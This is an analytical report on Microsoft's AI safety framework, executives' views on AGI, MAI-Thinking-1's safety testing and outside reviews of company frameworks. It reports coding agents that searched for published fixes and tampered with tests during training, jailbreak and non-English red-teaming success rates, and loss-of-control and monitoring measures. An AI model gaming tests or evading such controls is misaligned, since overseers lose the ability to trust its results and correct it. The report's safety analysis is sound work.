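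An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same interview, though it described his statement as "subtle". Patel had asked what would happen to Microsoft if another company had a model that kept learning on the job. In his scenario, copies of the model would work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, which would look almost like an intelligence explosion. His question was mainly about competition, and an executive can doubt that one company will dominate the market without doubting that AGI is possible.

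Nadella kept criticising the industry through most of 2026. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella starts blogging about AI* reports that in his first blog post he predicted a year in which attention would move from discovering what AI can do to spreading its use, and people would learn to tell "spectacle" from "substance". The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* reports that in June he warned AI companies that they could not keep promising mass job losses while demanding the power to build whatever they wanted. In September he called the industry "way too self-obsessed", a remark that Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*, used to criticise Microsoft AI's own leaders for their talk of "sci-fi futures". All three complaints concern how the industry behaves, so somebody who expected AGI next year could make any of them.

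Nadella's comments on what AI can do have changed more. In an interview with Semafor published on 21 October, he said that scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve as developers use more computing power and data, had worked "magically a lot better" than he would have imagined in 2018. *Microsoft CEO defends 'superintelligence' term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reports that Nadella also said in the interview that President Trump had chosen the name "superintelligence" and that it was "as good a name as anything". Nadella now writes about "Super Intelligence", but this does not mean he has come round to Suleyman's view, because he uses the term for systems that companies are deploying today, while Suleyman means AI that goes far beyond people.

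In November Nadella told reporters that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which reprints much of The Verge's report, includes a qualification that its headline omits. Nadella said he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level" people had to ask how society would organise itself around AGI. He took AGI seriously as a premise but gave no date for it.

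Nadella has changed his mind most clearly about monopoly. In February 2025 he said he didn't see one company winning the whole market for models, because business customers want several suppliers, open-source models would compete, and governments would step in. In November 2026 he described a model that "sees anything and learns it", which is close to the scenario Patel had put to him a year earlier. If it left the world with only one firm, he said, "then it's over". The warning also suits Microsoft. He was answering a question about Anthropic's new office products, and Microsoft had just put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot, according to *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Constantin, 2026).

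Calling Nadella an AGI sceptic could mean he thinks AGI is badly defined, far off, or not dangerous. He has said plainly that it is badly defined. In 2025 he implied that it was some way off when he complained about "AGI hype" and set a growth target that the world was nowhere near, though that implication has weakened as models have improved. He has not dismissed the danger in any of these interviews, and in October 2026 he said that "alignment seems elusive". His view of the danger matters most for Microsoft's safety rules, because a company can test for dangerous abilities without agreeing on what to call them.

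### Where a belief about timing enters the framework

Microsoft's framework does not use the term AGI. Microsoft decides whether to screen a model largely by its training compute, and what to do next by its performance on tests. An executive's beliefs about AGI should therefore not affect the result for a given model. The autonomy levels also avoid Nadella's objection about definitions, since they refer to hours or days of human work instead of "all" tasks.

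Beliefs matter more in the parts of the framework that deal with preparation.

| Part of the framework | What it depends on | Effect of expecting powerful AI later |
|---|---|---|
| First screening | Mostly training compute, through the law | None |
| Deeper assessment | Benchmark results | Little |
| List of tracked capabilities | What could emerge in the "short-to-medium term" | A shorter list |
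| Levels for loss of control | Research with no deadline | Later levels |
| Security for critical models | Future investment | Later spending |
| Release decision | Executives' judgement of benefits and remaining risk | Possibly a more relaxed decision |

The "short-to-medium term" limit is the most important of these. Microsoft tracks only capabilities it believes could emerge within that period and leaves "longer-term or more speculative" ones to research. It does not say how many years that period covers. Suleyman expected the abilities he warns about within five years or perhaps ten. Five years might count as the medium term, but ten probably would not, so his estimate leaves open whether the framework should cover those abilities.

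Some limit makes sense, because testing for every danger anyone could imagine would leave Microsoft's staff less time for the ones that today's models might pose. Microsoft also looks for new risks through open-ended testing, conversations with outside experts and incident reports, and then judges how severe and how likely each one is. But the estimate of likelihood again depends on what people expect. Someone who thinks a risk is very unlikely can easily leave it off the list, and then nobody has to test for it.

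Timing matters for spending because some safeguards take years to build. Suppose the security for a critical model takes two years to develop. Executives who expect such a model in five years could reasonably wait three years before starting. If the model arrives in two, they will have nothing ready and will have to either stop work on it or protect it badly. They could make this mistake even if they took the danger seriously. When Patel asked about misaligned agents, Nadella said that Microsoft should set aside computing power for alignment, but he gave no amount.

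Nothing shows that Nadella is one of the unnamed executives who decide on releases, but they probably work under him. Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* describes him as much more hands-on than he used to be. His enthusiasm for wide use of AI could lead them to give more weight to a model's benefits, but his concern about liability could just as easily make them more cautious.

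### Whether scepticism explains the missing levels

Microsoft still has no risk levels for loss of control, and Nadella's view that AGI was hype may explain why. The timing gives this some support, since the first version of the framework came out in the same month as his interview with Patel and did not include loss of control.

However, the first version already included a critical level for a model that could automate all AI research and development. Microsoft probably wouldn't have written that level if its leaders thought such AI was a fantasy. Nadella also discussed uncontrolled AI that month, so he had at least thought about the problem.

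The framework's treatment of harmful manipulation is even better evidence against this explanation. Microsoft added harmful manipulation to the framework at the same time as loss of control, in a nearly identical passage, and has published no levels for either. A person can dismiss AGI completely and still worry that chatbots manipulate people, so if doubts about AGI had held up the work on loss of control, Microsoft should have made more progress on manipulation than on loss of control.

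Regulation explains the timing better, since the European Code already required its signatories to assess both risks. Lawyers could have written those two entries whatever Nadella believed. But regulation does not fully explain why the entries are so thin, because the Code also calls for measurable levels.

Microsoft probably added the risks because regulators had named them. It likely hadn't yet done the research needed to write levels for them and had some legal reason to avoid precise promises. Scepticism about AGI may have delayed that research, since a company that expected to lose control of AI soon would probably have started it earlier. Nothing Microsoft has published confirms this.

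Nadella sounded much more worried by the autumn of 2026, yet Microsoft had published no new levels by early December. That suggests his opinions do not directly shape the framework, although two months is a short time for a large company to rewrite a policy. Even if Microsoft adds levels at its next review, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Nadella or the regulators prompted the change, because New York's law will have just taken effect.

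### Liability as a way to keep control

Nadella's interest in liability could also make Microsoft more careful. A company that has to pay for harm its AI causes has a reason to limit what the AI can do, whatever it believes about AGI. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft would have to take on its own liability, and that this was why he preferred to deploy AI where he could govern its scope.

Nadella (2026) developed the idea in an essay of 10 October 2026, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. Engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to particular lines of code, he writes, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give models access to their most sensitive data and let them take important actions. He argues that companies cannot hand responsibility to the model's developer, and should treat a model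 as they would an employee with broad access who might make a mistake or be influenced by someone else.

The controls therefore have to be outside the model. He takes this from a 1970s computer security rule that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Every important action should leave a record that people can read and the model cannot alter. No model should be the only check on its own work. Companies can use models to test one another, but he warns that this may leave one opaque model monitoring another. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

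Some of this is stricter than Microsoft's framework. Nadella calls a readable chain of thought "a non-negotiable", although he accepts that a model's written reasoning may not match what it is doing. Eight months earlier, Microsoft had removed automated monitoring of chains of thought from the framework's list of examples. The emergency brake would also make a good starting point for the missing loss-of-control levels. Microsoft could rate a model high if it sometimes kept working after an authorised person told it to stop, and critical if nobody could reliably stop it from outside.

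But Nadella is writing mainly for companies that use models. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and does not discuss when a developer should halt a training run, which is the decision Suleyman's pledge is about. He also has a commercial interest, since Microsoft sells Agent 365, a product for managing AI agents. His advice could still be right, and a company that has to sell these controls to demanding customers may well make them better.

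Liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected cost of $10 billion. A company worth $2 trillion can lose at most $2 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. If the release would earn $5 billion, the company gains by going ahead even though everyone else is worse off on average. Courts also act only after the harm, and only if someone survives to sue.

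Patel also pointed out that some countries might have more permissive laws. Nadella replied that the world already knows how to punish rogue states and criminals. That is only partly reassuring, because punishment would not restore control over a system that had already escaped. Liability is probably most useful for ordinary agents that do limited damage, such as deleting a customer's files, where a company can pay for its mistakes and learn from them.

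### Nadella and Suleyman on superintelligence

Nadella and Suleyman now agree on a good deal. In his 2025 essay, Suleyman asked how anyone would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, "let alone align" it, and he has since argued that containment has to come first. Nadella's essay also puts containment before alignment, which is a notable change of emphasis for him. As Patel reminded him, he wrote in a 2017 book that people might be creating "a new species, one whose intelligence may have no upper limits", the kind of unlimited AI that Suleyman's programme rejects.

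Nadella came closest to a public reconciliation with Suleyman in a post on X on 13 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that he called superintelligence "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, and presented Suleyman's code of conduct as part of Microsoft's strategy. He also welcomed "deliberate pacing" and "embedded evaluators", outside testers who work inside a laboratory. His response was warmer than Suleyman's, which mostly listed obstacles to Anthropic's plan for such evaluators. In November, Nadella said he followed Suleyman's view that companies should not give models rights, but added that he was not "dogmatic about it". None of these statements addresses their disagreement over whether AGI is a useful idea.

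They also still talk about AI very differently. In an interview headlined *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman called the technology "basically the most valuable" of all time and argued that Microsoft could not depend on another company for it forever. Nadella, by contrast, advised companies in an early December essay to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing a model, according to *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026). These views need not conflict, because a company can train the most powerful model it can and sell most customers something cheaper. But if Microsoft had to choose between the two, Nadella would have the final say over spending.

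Their most serious disagreement may be about who should have powerful AI. Nadella worries that a few companies will control it, and he wants both closed and open-source models to thrive. Suleyman's book argues that AI is hard to contain because it spreads so easily. Both dangers are real, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If a developer releases a model's weights, a monopoly becomes less likely, but the developer can no longer recall the model. Nadella's emergency brake would then work only on copies whose owners had chosen to install it.

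## What Microsoft's reports on its released models show

So far, the best released model for judging Microsoft's promises is MAI-Thinking-1, the company's first in-house reasoning model (one that writes out a chain of thought before it answers). Microsoft launched it in June 2026, four months after revising the framework. Neither the model card nor the safety sections of the technical report gives a rating on any of the five tracked capabilities. Microsoft AI tested at length whether the model refuses harmful requests, but it left out structured tests of how much the model could help someone do serious harm. This probably broke no rule, because the model was fairly small and some way behind the best models.

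### What Microsoft AI tested

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has two sentences on safety. In the first, the company writes that it built the model on humanist superintelligence principles, and in the second it refers readers to the technical report. Microsoft is the model's provider, but under several other headings, including the acceptable use policy and the summary of training data, the card has only the line "The provider has not supplied this information".

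The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, discloses far more about how the company trained the model and what went wrong. But it puts "structured dangerous-capability / uplift evaluations" out of scope for the release. An uplift evaluation compares what people can do with and without a model's help, for example in planning a biological weapon. The framework's weapons and cyber ratings depend on this kind of evidence. The report's table of contents has no entry for the framework, autonomy or loss of control.

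| Tracked capability | Nearest test in the report | Who ran it | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Whether the model refuses dangerous questions | Microsoft AI | None |
| Offensive cyberoperations | Refusals, and attempts to misuse the model for hacking | Microsoft AI, Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors | None |
| Advanced autonomy | Coding and tool-use benchmarks | Microsoft AI | None |
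| Loss of control | Checks for cheating during training | Microsoft AI | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Refusals on elections and politics | Microsoft AI | None |

The model did reasonably well in refusal tests. Microsoft AI compared it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight categories of harm and found that it balanced safety and helpfulness better in five, with some of the largest gains on weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft AI also tried about 9,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. Simple tricks worked 4.4% of the time, combinations of tricks 17.6%, and adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's answers, 26.8%. Adaptive attacks worked between 25% and 32% of the time on three rival models, but those figures include the effect of any filters that the providers run around their models.

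MAI-Thinking-1 refuses about as well as its competitors, but a persistent attacker still gets past its refusals about a quarter of the time. Uplift tests would have measured how much the model could then help the attacker, which depends on its knowledge.

Microsoft AI's own red team, whose members try to make the model misbehave, ran more than 2,170 scenarios over fifteen rounds, pressing the model for five to ten turns in each. In the areas that the company most wanted to fix, attacks succeeded about 22% less often against the final candidate than before the fixes. Unnamed vendors and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is separate from the product teams, also tested the model. In Yoruba, Burmese and four other languages, they got it to answer questions that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft AI retrained it and reports closing much of that gap.

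### Evidence on autonomy and loss of control

Microsoft AI's red team did not test the model's use of tools as an agent, even though the company trained the model to work as a coding agent and sells it as one. The model solved 73.5% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and 46.0% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. It can clearly do some programming alone, but the framework's autonomy levels refer to hours and days of human work, which nobody can work out from these scores.

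The report does contain some evidence on how the model behaves when it is trained with rewards. Microsoft AI gave coding agents real software faults to fix and rewarded them when their code passed hidden tests. It used a language model to look for cheating and had people check the flagged cases. Some agents searched the internet or the project's history for the published fix, and some tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI cut off or restricted internet access, deleted the later project history and restored the test files before grading. It admits that other methods, such as altering the testing software, are hard to prevent.

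METR found similar cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft AI treats it mainly as a training problem, and its discussion does not cover how often the cheating happened or whether the finished model still cheats. Both facts would help anyone writing the missing loss-of-control levels.

During training, agents worked in sealed containers that had no network access by default, and the system destroyed each container after use. This is containment in Suleyman's narrower sense, although Microsoft AI also wanted the isolation so that training runs would be repeatable.

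The company also rewarded the model for reasoning in English. During training, foreign words had begun to appear in its chains of thought, and they tended to coincide with instability. Each non-English word reduced a language reward, which started at 1, by 0.005, so 200 such words brought it to zero. The rule was meant to keep training stable. It also kept the reasoning in words that supervisors can read, as Suleyman wants, though it does not make that reasoning honest.

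Finally, an unsafe answer received the lowest possible reward, however good it was otherwise. Microsoft AI had found that averaging the scores would not work. In one audit, its model for predicting human preferences gave 87.8% of the answers that broke safety policy a score of three or more out of five. The draft code extends this method from a model's answers to its actions by counting any violation as a failure.

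### Whether the framework required an assessment

Whether Microsoft had to screen MAI-Thinking-1 depends mainly on its training compute. A common rule of thumb puts this at six operations per active parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them on any one token. Its main pre-training run covered 30 trillion tokens:

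6 × (35 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A further stage that Microsoft AI calls mid-training covered 3.55 trillion tokens and brings the total to about 7.0 × 10^24.

The hardware figures give a similar estimate. The main run used 8,192 chips at about 20% of their peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second each. It lost 51 hours, or 10% of its length, to overhead, leaving about 459 productive hours. Multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the productive time gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 6.3 × 10^24 by the rule of thumb.

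Both figures are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and far below the American threshold of 10^26. But the EU counts all the compute used in training, and California's law expressly includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. Microsoft AI describes that stage in detail but doesn't give its total compute. Reinforcement learning would have had to use another 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to put the model over the EU threshold.

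That is possible. The company's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips, which would need about two weeks if they worked as fast and as efficiently as the pre-training chips. They were probably less efficient, because most were generating attempts, which chips do more slowly than pre-training.

The framework's rule on fine-tuning could apply even sooner. MAI-Thinking-1 is a base model, MAI-Base-1, with a great deal of further training, and a third of the base model's compute is only about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

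| Compute used after mid-training | Total | Does the 2026 version require screening? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.3 × 10^24 | Below 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 2.3 to 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 to 10^25 | Yes, if reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning |
| Above 3.0 × 10^24 | Above 10^25 | Yes, through the EU AI Act |

Microsoft could settle the matter by publishing one number. Even if the framework required a screening, it probably did not require the tests that Microsoft AI left out. Those tests are part of the deeper assessment, which is only for models with "frontier capabilities", and MAI-Thinking-1 probably lacks them. Of the main coding and science benchmarks in the report, SWE-Bench Pro most clearly meets the framework's 70% rule. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on it, while the best model in the comparison scored 58.6%. Microsoft AI also writes that the model "does not lead the field".

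The February 2025 version of the framework would almost certainly not have required a screening of this model. Its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP was about 14 times what Microsoft AI used before reinforcement learning. Below that threshold, it covered only models that Microsoft was optimising for, or expected to have, abilities beyond the existing frontier, but Microsoft AI presents this model as strong for its size.

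The missing ratings are therefore consistent with the framework. Microsoft promises to publish a risk classification for models that go through its approval process, so the most likely explanation is that MAI-Thinking-1 never reached that process. But Microsoft could have tested it anyway. It considers the model competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and testing a first model would have been an easy way to practise.

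### The hill-climbing machine

Microsoft AI is prouder of its development process than of the model. It calls the process a "hill-climbing machine", after the standard computing method of making a change, measuring the result, keeping the change if it helped, and repeating. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes the aim as a repeatable system that can absorb better data, stronger rewards and more compute.

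In pre-training, researchers test each proposed change on a series of models, from 365 million active parameters up to about 36 billion, because many improvements fade as models grow. Changes that still help in the larger models become part of the new baseline. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem 128 times, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely and answers like the failed ones less likely. The system mostly discards problems that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, because the model can learn little from attempts that nearly all have the same result.

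Microsoft trained the model partly on its own outputs, through a step called self-distillation. When a run collapsed, or when researchers finished a better base model partway through, they collected about a million successful pieces of reasoning from the earlier run, trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them, and continued from there. They also trained three specialist models, for science and mathematics, for agentic coding, and for helpfulness and safety, and combined them into one model in much the same way. This is consistent with the report's phrase "without distillation from third-party models", because the examples came from Microsoft's own models.

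This is very different from recursive self-improvement, in which AI would do the researchers' job. In Microsoft AI's process, the model supplies worked examples while people choose the architecture, the problems and the rewards. The examples save its successor from relearning how to solve an equation, but do not make it better at designing training runs. Microsoft AI describes the gains as "log-linear", meaning that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before, whereas in runaway self-improvement each gain would take less.

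AI already does some of the supporting work. A language-model agent turned code changes from GitHub into practice tasks, and 265,617 of about 4.9 million candidates passed every check. A version of MAI-Base-1 also helps grade answers during training. If Microsoft wanted to automate more of its research, this process would be a good place to start, because an agent can easily propose changes and keep those that raise a score.

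### Newer models

MAI-Base-2 is a much clearer case for the framework. Microsoft announced it on 15 October 2026, after finishing its pre-training. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power. Ehsan (2026) also reports the computing claim in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*.

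A model with 80 billion active parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after training on about 21 trillion tokens. If Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 30 trillion tokens, as it did MAI-Base-1, it used about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. MAI-Base-2 is therefore probably above the EU's threshold and well below the American one. If so, the framework would already have required Microsoft to screen the model twice, once during pre-training and once at the end, although the company does not have to publish anything before it decides on a release. Microsoft would also find it harder to argue that the European Code's duty to set loss-of-control tiers does not apply to it yet.

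The state laws may take longer to apply to Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first notable model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) predicts that the compute behind frontier models will increase a thousandfold over three years, or about tenfold a year. If the compute behind Microsoft's own models grew that fast, one would pass 10^26 FLOP in the second half of 2027. Judging by these two models, California could not penalise Microsoft for breaking its own framework until then.

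Microsoft announced seven more models on 17 November. The five named in gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) include MAI Code 2, for GitHub Copilot, and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, apparently for security work. A rule based mainly on compute can miss specialised models like the cyber model. The framework tracks offensive cyberoperations as a capability, but it may not require Microsoft to screen MAI Cyber 2 Flash if the model is small, as models named "Flash" usually are.

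### Models that Microsoft hosts

The strongest models in Microsoft's products have mostly come from other companies. Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft also uses Anthropic's. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July Microsoft began moving some features in its apps from both companies' models to its own. *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that Microsoft's model in Excel is on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks, but this result doesn't show how the model does on harder ones.

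OpenAI and Anthropic test these models for severe risks under their own safety frameworks. Microsoft reviews the products it builds on them under its general AI rules, and applies its Frontier Governance Framework only if it retrains such a model substantially. When the developer's compute is unknown, the threshold for substantial retraining is roughly half the compute used for all of MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training. Teaching a model to use spreadsheets would take far less.

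According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 by fine-tuning the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, and trained its Phi models partly on the outputs of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Training a new model on another model's outputs can pass on a good deal of ability with little compute, so neither of the framework's compute rules would be likely to cover this kind of training.

The public knows more about the risks of some hosted models than about those of MAI-Thinking-1. OpenAI, for example, published its risk ratings for GPT-5.6. When Microsoft replaces such a model with its own, customers may get a model that is less dangerous because it is less capable, but they lose the published assessment.

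### What the company-wide reports add

Microsoft also describes its framework in two broader reports on its AI governance. It submitted the first, Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), to the OECD two months after publishing the original framework. In discussing risk evaluation, Microsoft repeats the three capabilities it then tracked and its promise to pause. The report describes what will happen to highly capable models but gives no example of one that has been through the process.

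Microsoft acknowledges in the filing that many widely used benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings", but the framework's first screening relies on benchmarks.

The filing also helps explain why Microsoft's AI Red Team tested MAI-Thinking-1. The team tests models that the company designates as high risk, while teams building other models usually test their own. If this was still the practice in 2026, Microsoft presumably designated MAI-Thinking-1 as high risk under its general rules. That designation is separate from a "high" rating under the framework.

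The 2026 transparency report has more evidence of activity. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses of AI, over 30% of them involving agents, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. The AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. These figures suggest that the general programme is busy, but they count reviews of products and uses, so they do not show how many models Microsoft has screened under the framework or whether any has reached the deeper assessment.

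Microsoft also writes that it added loss of control to the framework because agents' growing abilities can increase the risk of people losing effective control, a reason missing from the framework's change log. In the same passage, it argues that evaluating models one at a time works less well for agents, which may combine several models with tools, memory and permissions. The framework still rates models one at a time, so a safe rating for an MAI model would be weak evidence that a Copilot agent is safe if the agent combines that model with one from OpenAI and has access to a company's files.

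## How outside reviewers have judged Microsoft's framework

In December 2025, two research groups published detailed comparisons of Microsoft's framework with those of eleven other companies. Their results seem to conflict because they measured different things. METR checked whether each of nine elements was present and found all nine in Microsoft's text. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), writing for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored how fully each company described the kind of risk management expected in aviation or nuclear power. They gave Microsoft's framework 18%.

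Both groups read the February 2025 version of the framework, so neither result covers the February 2026 revision. METR (2025) had already included the earlier version in a March 2025 edition of its comparison.

### What 18% means

Stelling and colleagues marked each company on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted parts. Two researchers did the first round of marking, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasons for every mark, with the passages it relied on, so anyone can dispute them.

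| Part | Microsoft | Range for all twelve | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 7–32% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 13% | 5–28% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 5–41% | 21% |
| Governance | 25% | 7–49% | 20% |
| Overall | 18% | 8–34% | 18% |

Microsoft tied with Amazon for sixth place. No company did well, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54%. Microsoft had the top marks for naming who is responsible for risks, for internal audit and for explaining its governance. It tied for last on identifying risks, partly because it left out loss of control and manipulation without giving a reason.

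A few different judgements could reorder the companies in the middle of the ranking. Google DeepMind is two points ahead of Microsoft, and xAI is two points behind. Raising Microsoft's mark for its pause rule by one step, from 25% to 50%, would add 0.8 points to its total.

The total also lets strengths in one area make up for gaps in another. Microsoft got 75% for giving employees safe ways to report concerns and 5% for measures against loss of control. After weighting, these marks add about 0.6 and 0.2 points to the total. The individual marks are therefore a better guide than the total to whether Microsoft could keep control of a powerful model.

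### The rule for stopping

Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 25% for its promise to pause development and deployment. Scores on this criterion ranged from 0% to 50%. They accepted that the commitment was clear, but wanted Microsoft to tie it to specific safeguard thresholds, so that nobody could dispute whether to pause, and to describe how a pause would work.

The reviewers' standard for full marks, that a company should pause whenever it cannot show that its safeguards meet the required level, resembles Suleyman's pledge. In its framework, Microsoft instead promises to pause once it identifies a risk it cannot handle. This criterion is therefore the closest thing to an outside test of the gap between Suleyman's words and the framework. No company got more than half marks on it.

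The two groups disagree most about xAI. Under its policy, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, and Stelling and colleagues gave this 50%, twice Microsoft's mark. METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among those with conditions for halting development. Much of the disagreement comes from the criteria, because Stelling and colleagues' criterion covers pausing "development and/or deployment", so a company can earn marks for shutting down a released system, while METR treats the two separately. METR's approach is more useful here because Suleyman's pledge is about development. Even by Stelling and colleagues' criterion, xAI's mark looks generous, since they say they mark down words like "may".

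Microsoft's promise to pause now compares better with other companies' promises, although its text has not changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Three of those four had received the top mark of 50%, and Anthropic's change, at least, came after the scoring. Microsoft kept its promise in the 2026 version of its framework. The clause itself makes no exception for what competitors do, but it is still just as vague about when to pause.

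### Loss of control and autonomy

Microsoft scored 5% for its measures against loss of control, close to the median of 6%. The highest score was OpenAI's 30%. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Microsoft's current two sentences on the subject do the same.

Naming loss of control as a risk made little difference to companies' scores for addressing it. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI listed it, or something close to it, as a threat. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 22% for its measures against the risk, Magic 5% and the other two 0%. Microsoft began naming the risk in February 2026, but its framework sets no levels or safeguards for it, so the company would probably still score near the bottom on this criterion.

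The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes Microsoft in a table of company frameworks and describes a key part of such policies as "if-then commitments". Microsoft's entry on loss of control lists no capability that would trigger a response, so it lacks the "if" part of such a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues also gave Microsoft little credit for mentioning automated monitoring of chains of thought. They understandably read it as a way to catch customers abusing a model, since Microsoft mentioned it in a passage about monitoring for abuse. Removing the mention in 2026 would therefore hardly affect the score.

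The reviewers oversimplified Microsoft's autonomy category by treating it as essentially AI research and development, when only its critical level mentions AI research. OpenAI's policy has a more useful threshold for self-improvement, which Stelling and colleagues single out because it contains numbers. A model crosses it if, for several months, the model helps produce generational improvements, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI's threshold could therefore apply well before Microsoft's, which requires full automation.

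### Words or numbers

Microsoft scored 25% for describing its thresholds in words (scores ranged from 10% to 50%) and 10% for putting numbers on them (0% to 25%). The reviewers objected to undefined words such as "meaningful", though this criticism is a little harsh for the autonomy levels, which refer to hours and days of human work. They also wanted Microsoft to name the benchmarks it uses in its first screening and the scores that would cause concern.

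Microsoft prefers to define thresholds in words because they leave it more flexibility. Stelling and colleagues reply that a company can revise a number too, and that a cautious estimate may be less arbitrary than an undefined word. They are mostly right, but a number can also be arbitrary, as their own marking shows. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to set up a full system of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The best public model at the time scored 48.8%. Anyone can check whether a model has passed 50%, and Magic tied for the best mark for numerical thresholds. But as the reviewers point out, Magic never explained why 50% on that benchmark should indicate danger.

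No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse. The reviewers give the example of requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time. MAI-Thinking-1 would have failed that standard, because adaptive attacks on it worked about a quarter of the time. The rival models in the same comparison would have failed too, which may be one reason companies avoid setting such standards.

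### Comparing risk with competitors

GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists Microsoft among six companies that consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The others are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. GovAI thinks measuring risk against a baseline is often appropriate because it shows how much worse a model makes things, but the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

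Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft a score of 10% for justifying that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk acceptable. They objected, among other things, to its comparison with currently available tools. They warn that companies can collectively raise risk through a series of small increases. For example, if six companies each think it acceptable to release a model that is 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, then after ten such releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10), although no company added much.

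A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons with that of the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release cannot change that baseline, though GovAI notes that OpenAI also considers competitors' models.

One argument for moving baselines is that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose work Microsoft contributes to, made this argument in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues cite it. That disadvantage is real, but Suleyman said Microsoft would accept it when he promised to stop.

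### Why the 2026 index does not grade Microsoft

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, but not Microsoft. The institute mainly chose companies with the most capable models, based on a public leaderboard from 11 April, and made sure to cover North America, Europe and Asia. Microsoft's own MAI-Thinking-1 came out in June, after the leaderboard date, and the stronger models in Microsoft's products belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were graded. This method is reasonable for choosing developers, but it leaves out a company whose products bring AI to a very large number of people.

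Microsoft might find the index harder to do well on than a review of its framework, because the index's risk assessment section covers the tests a company has actually run on its main models, including trials of how much they help people do harm. Microsoft left structured tests of that kind out of the MAI-Thinking-1 release.

The index also helps in interpreting Microsoft's 18%. For its section on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's criteria but had its own expert panel do the grading. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D, while Stelling and colleagues had given them 20% and 16%. Microsoft's 18% is between those two scores, so it may be closer to a poor pass than to the outright failure that the percentage suggests. The comparison is rough because the companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments.

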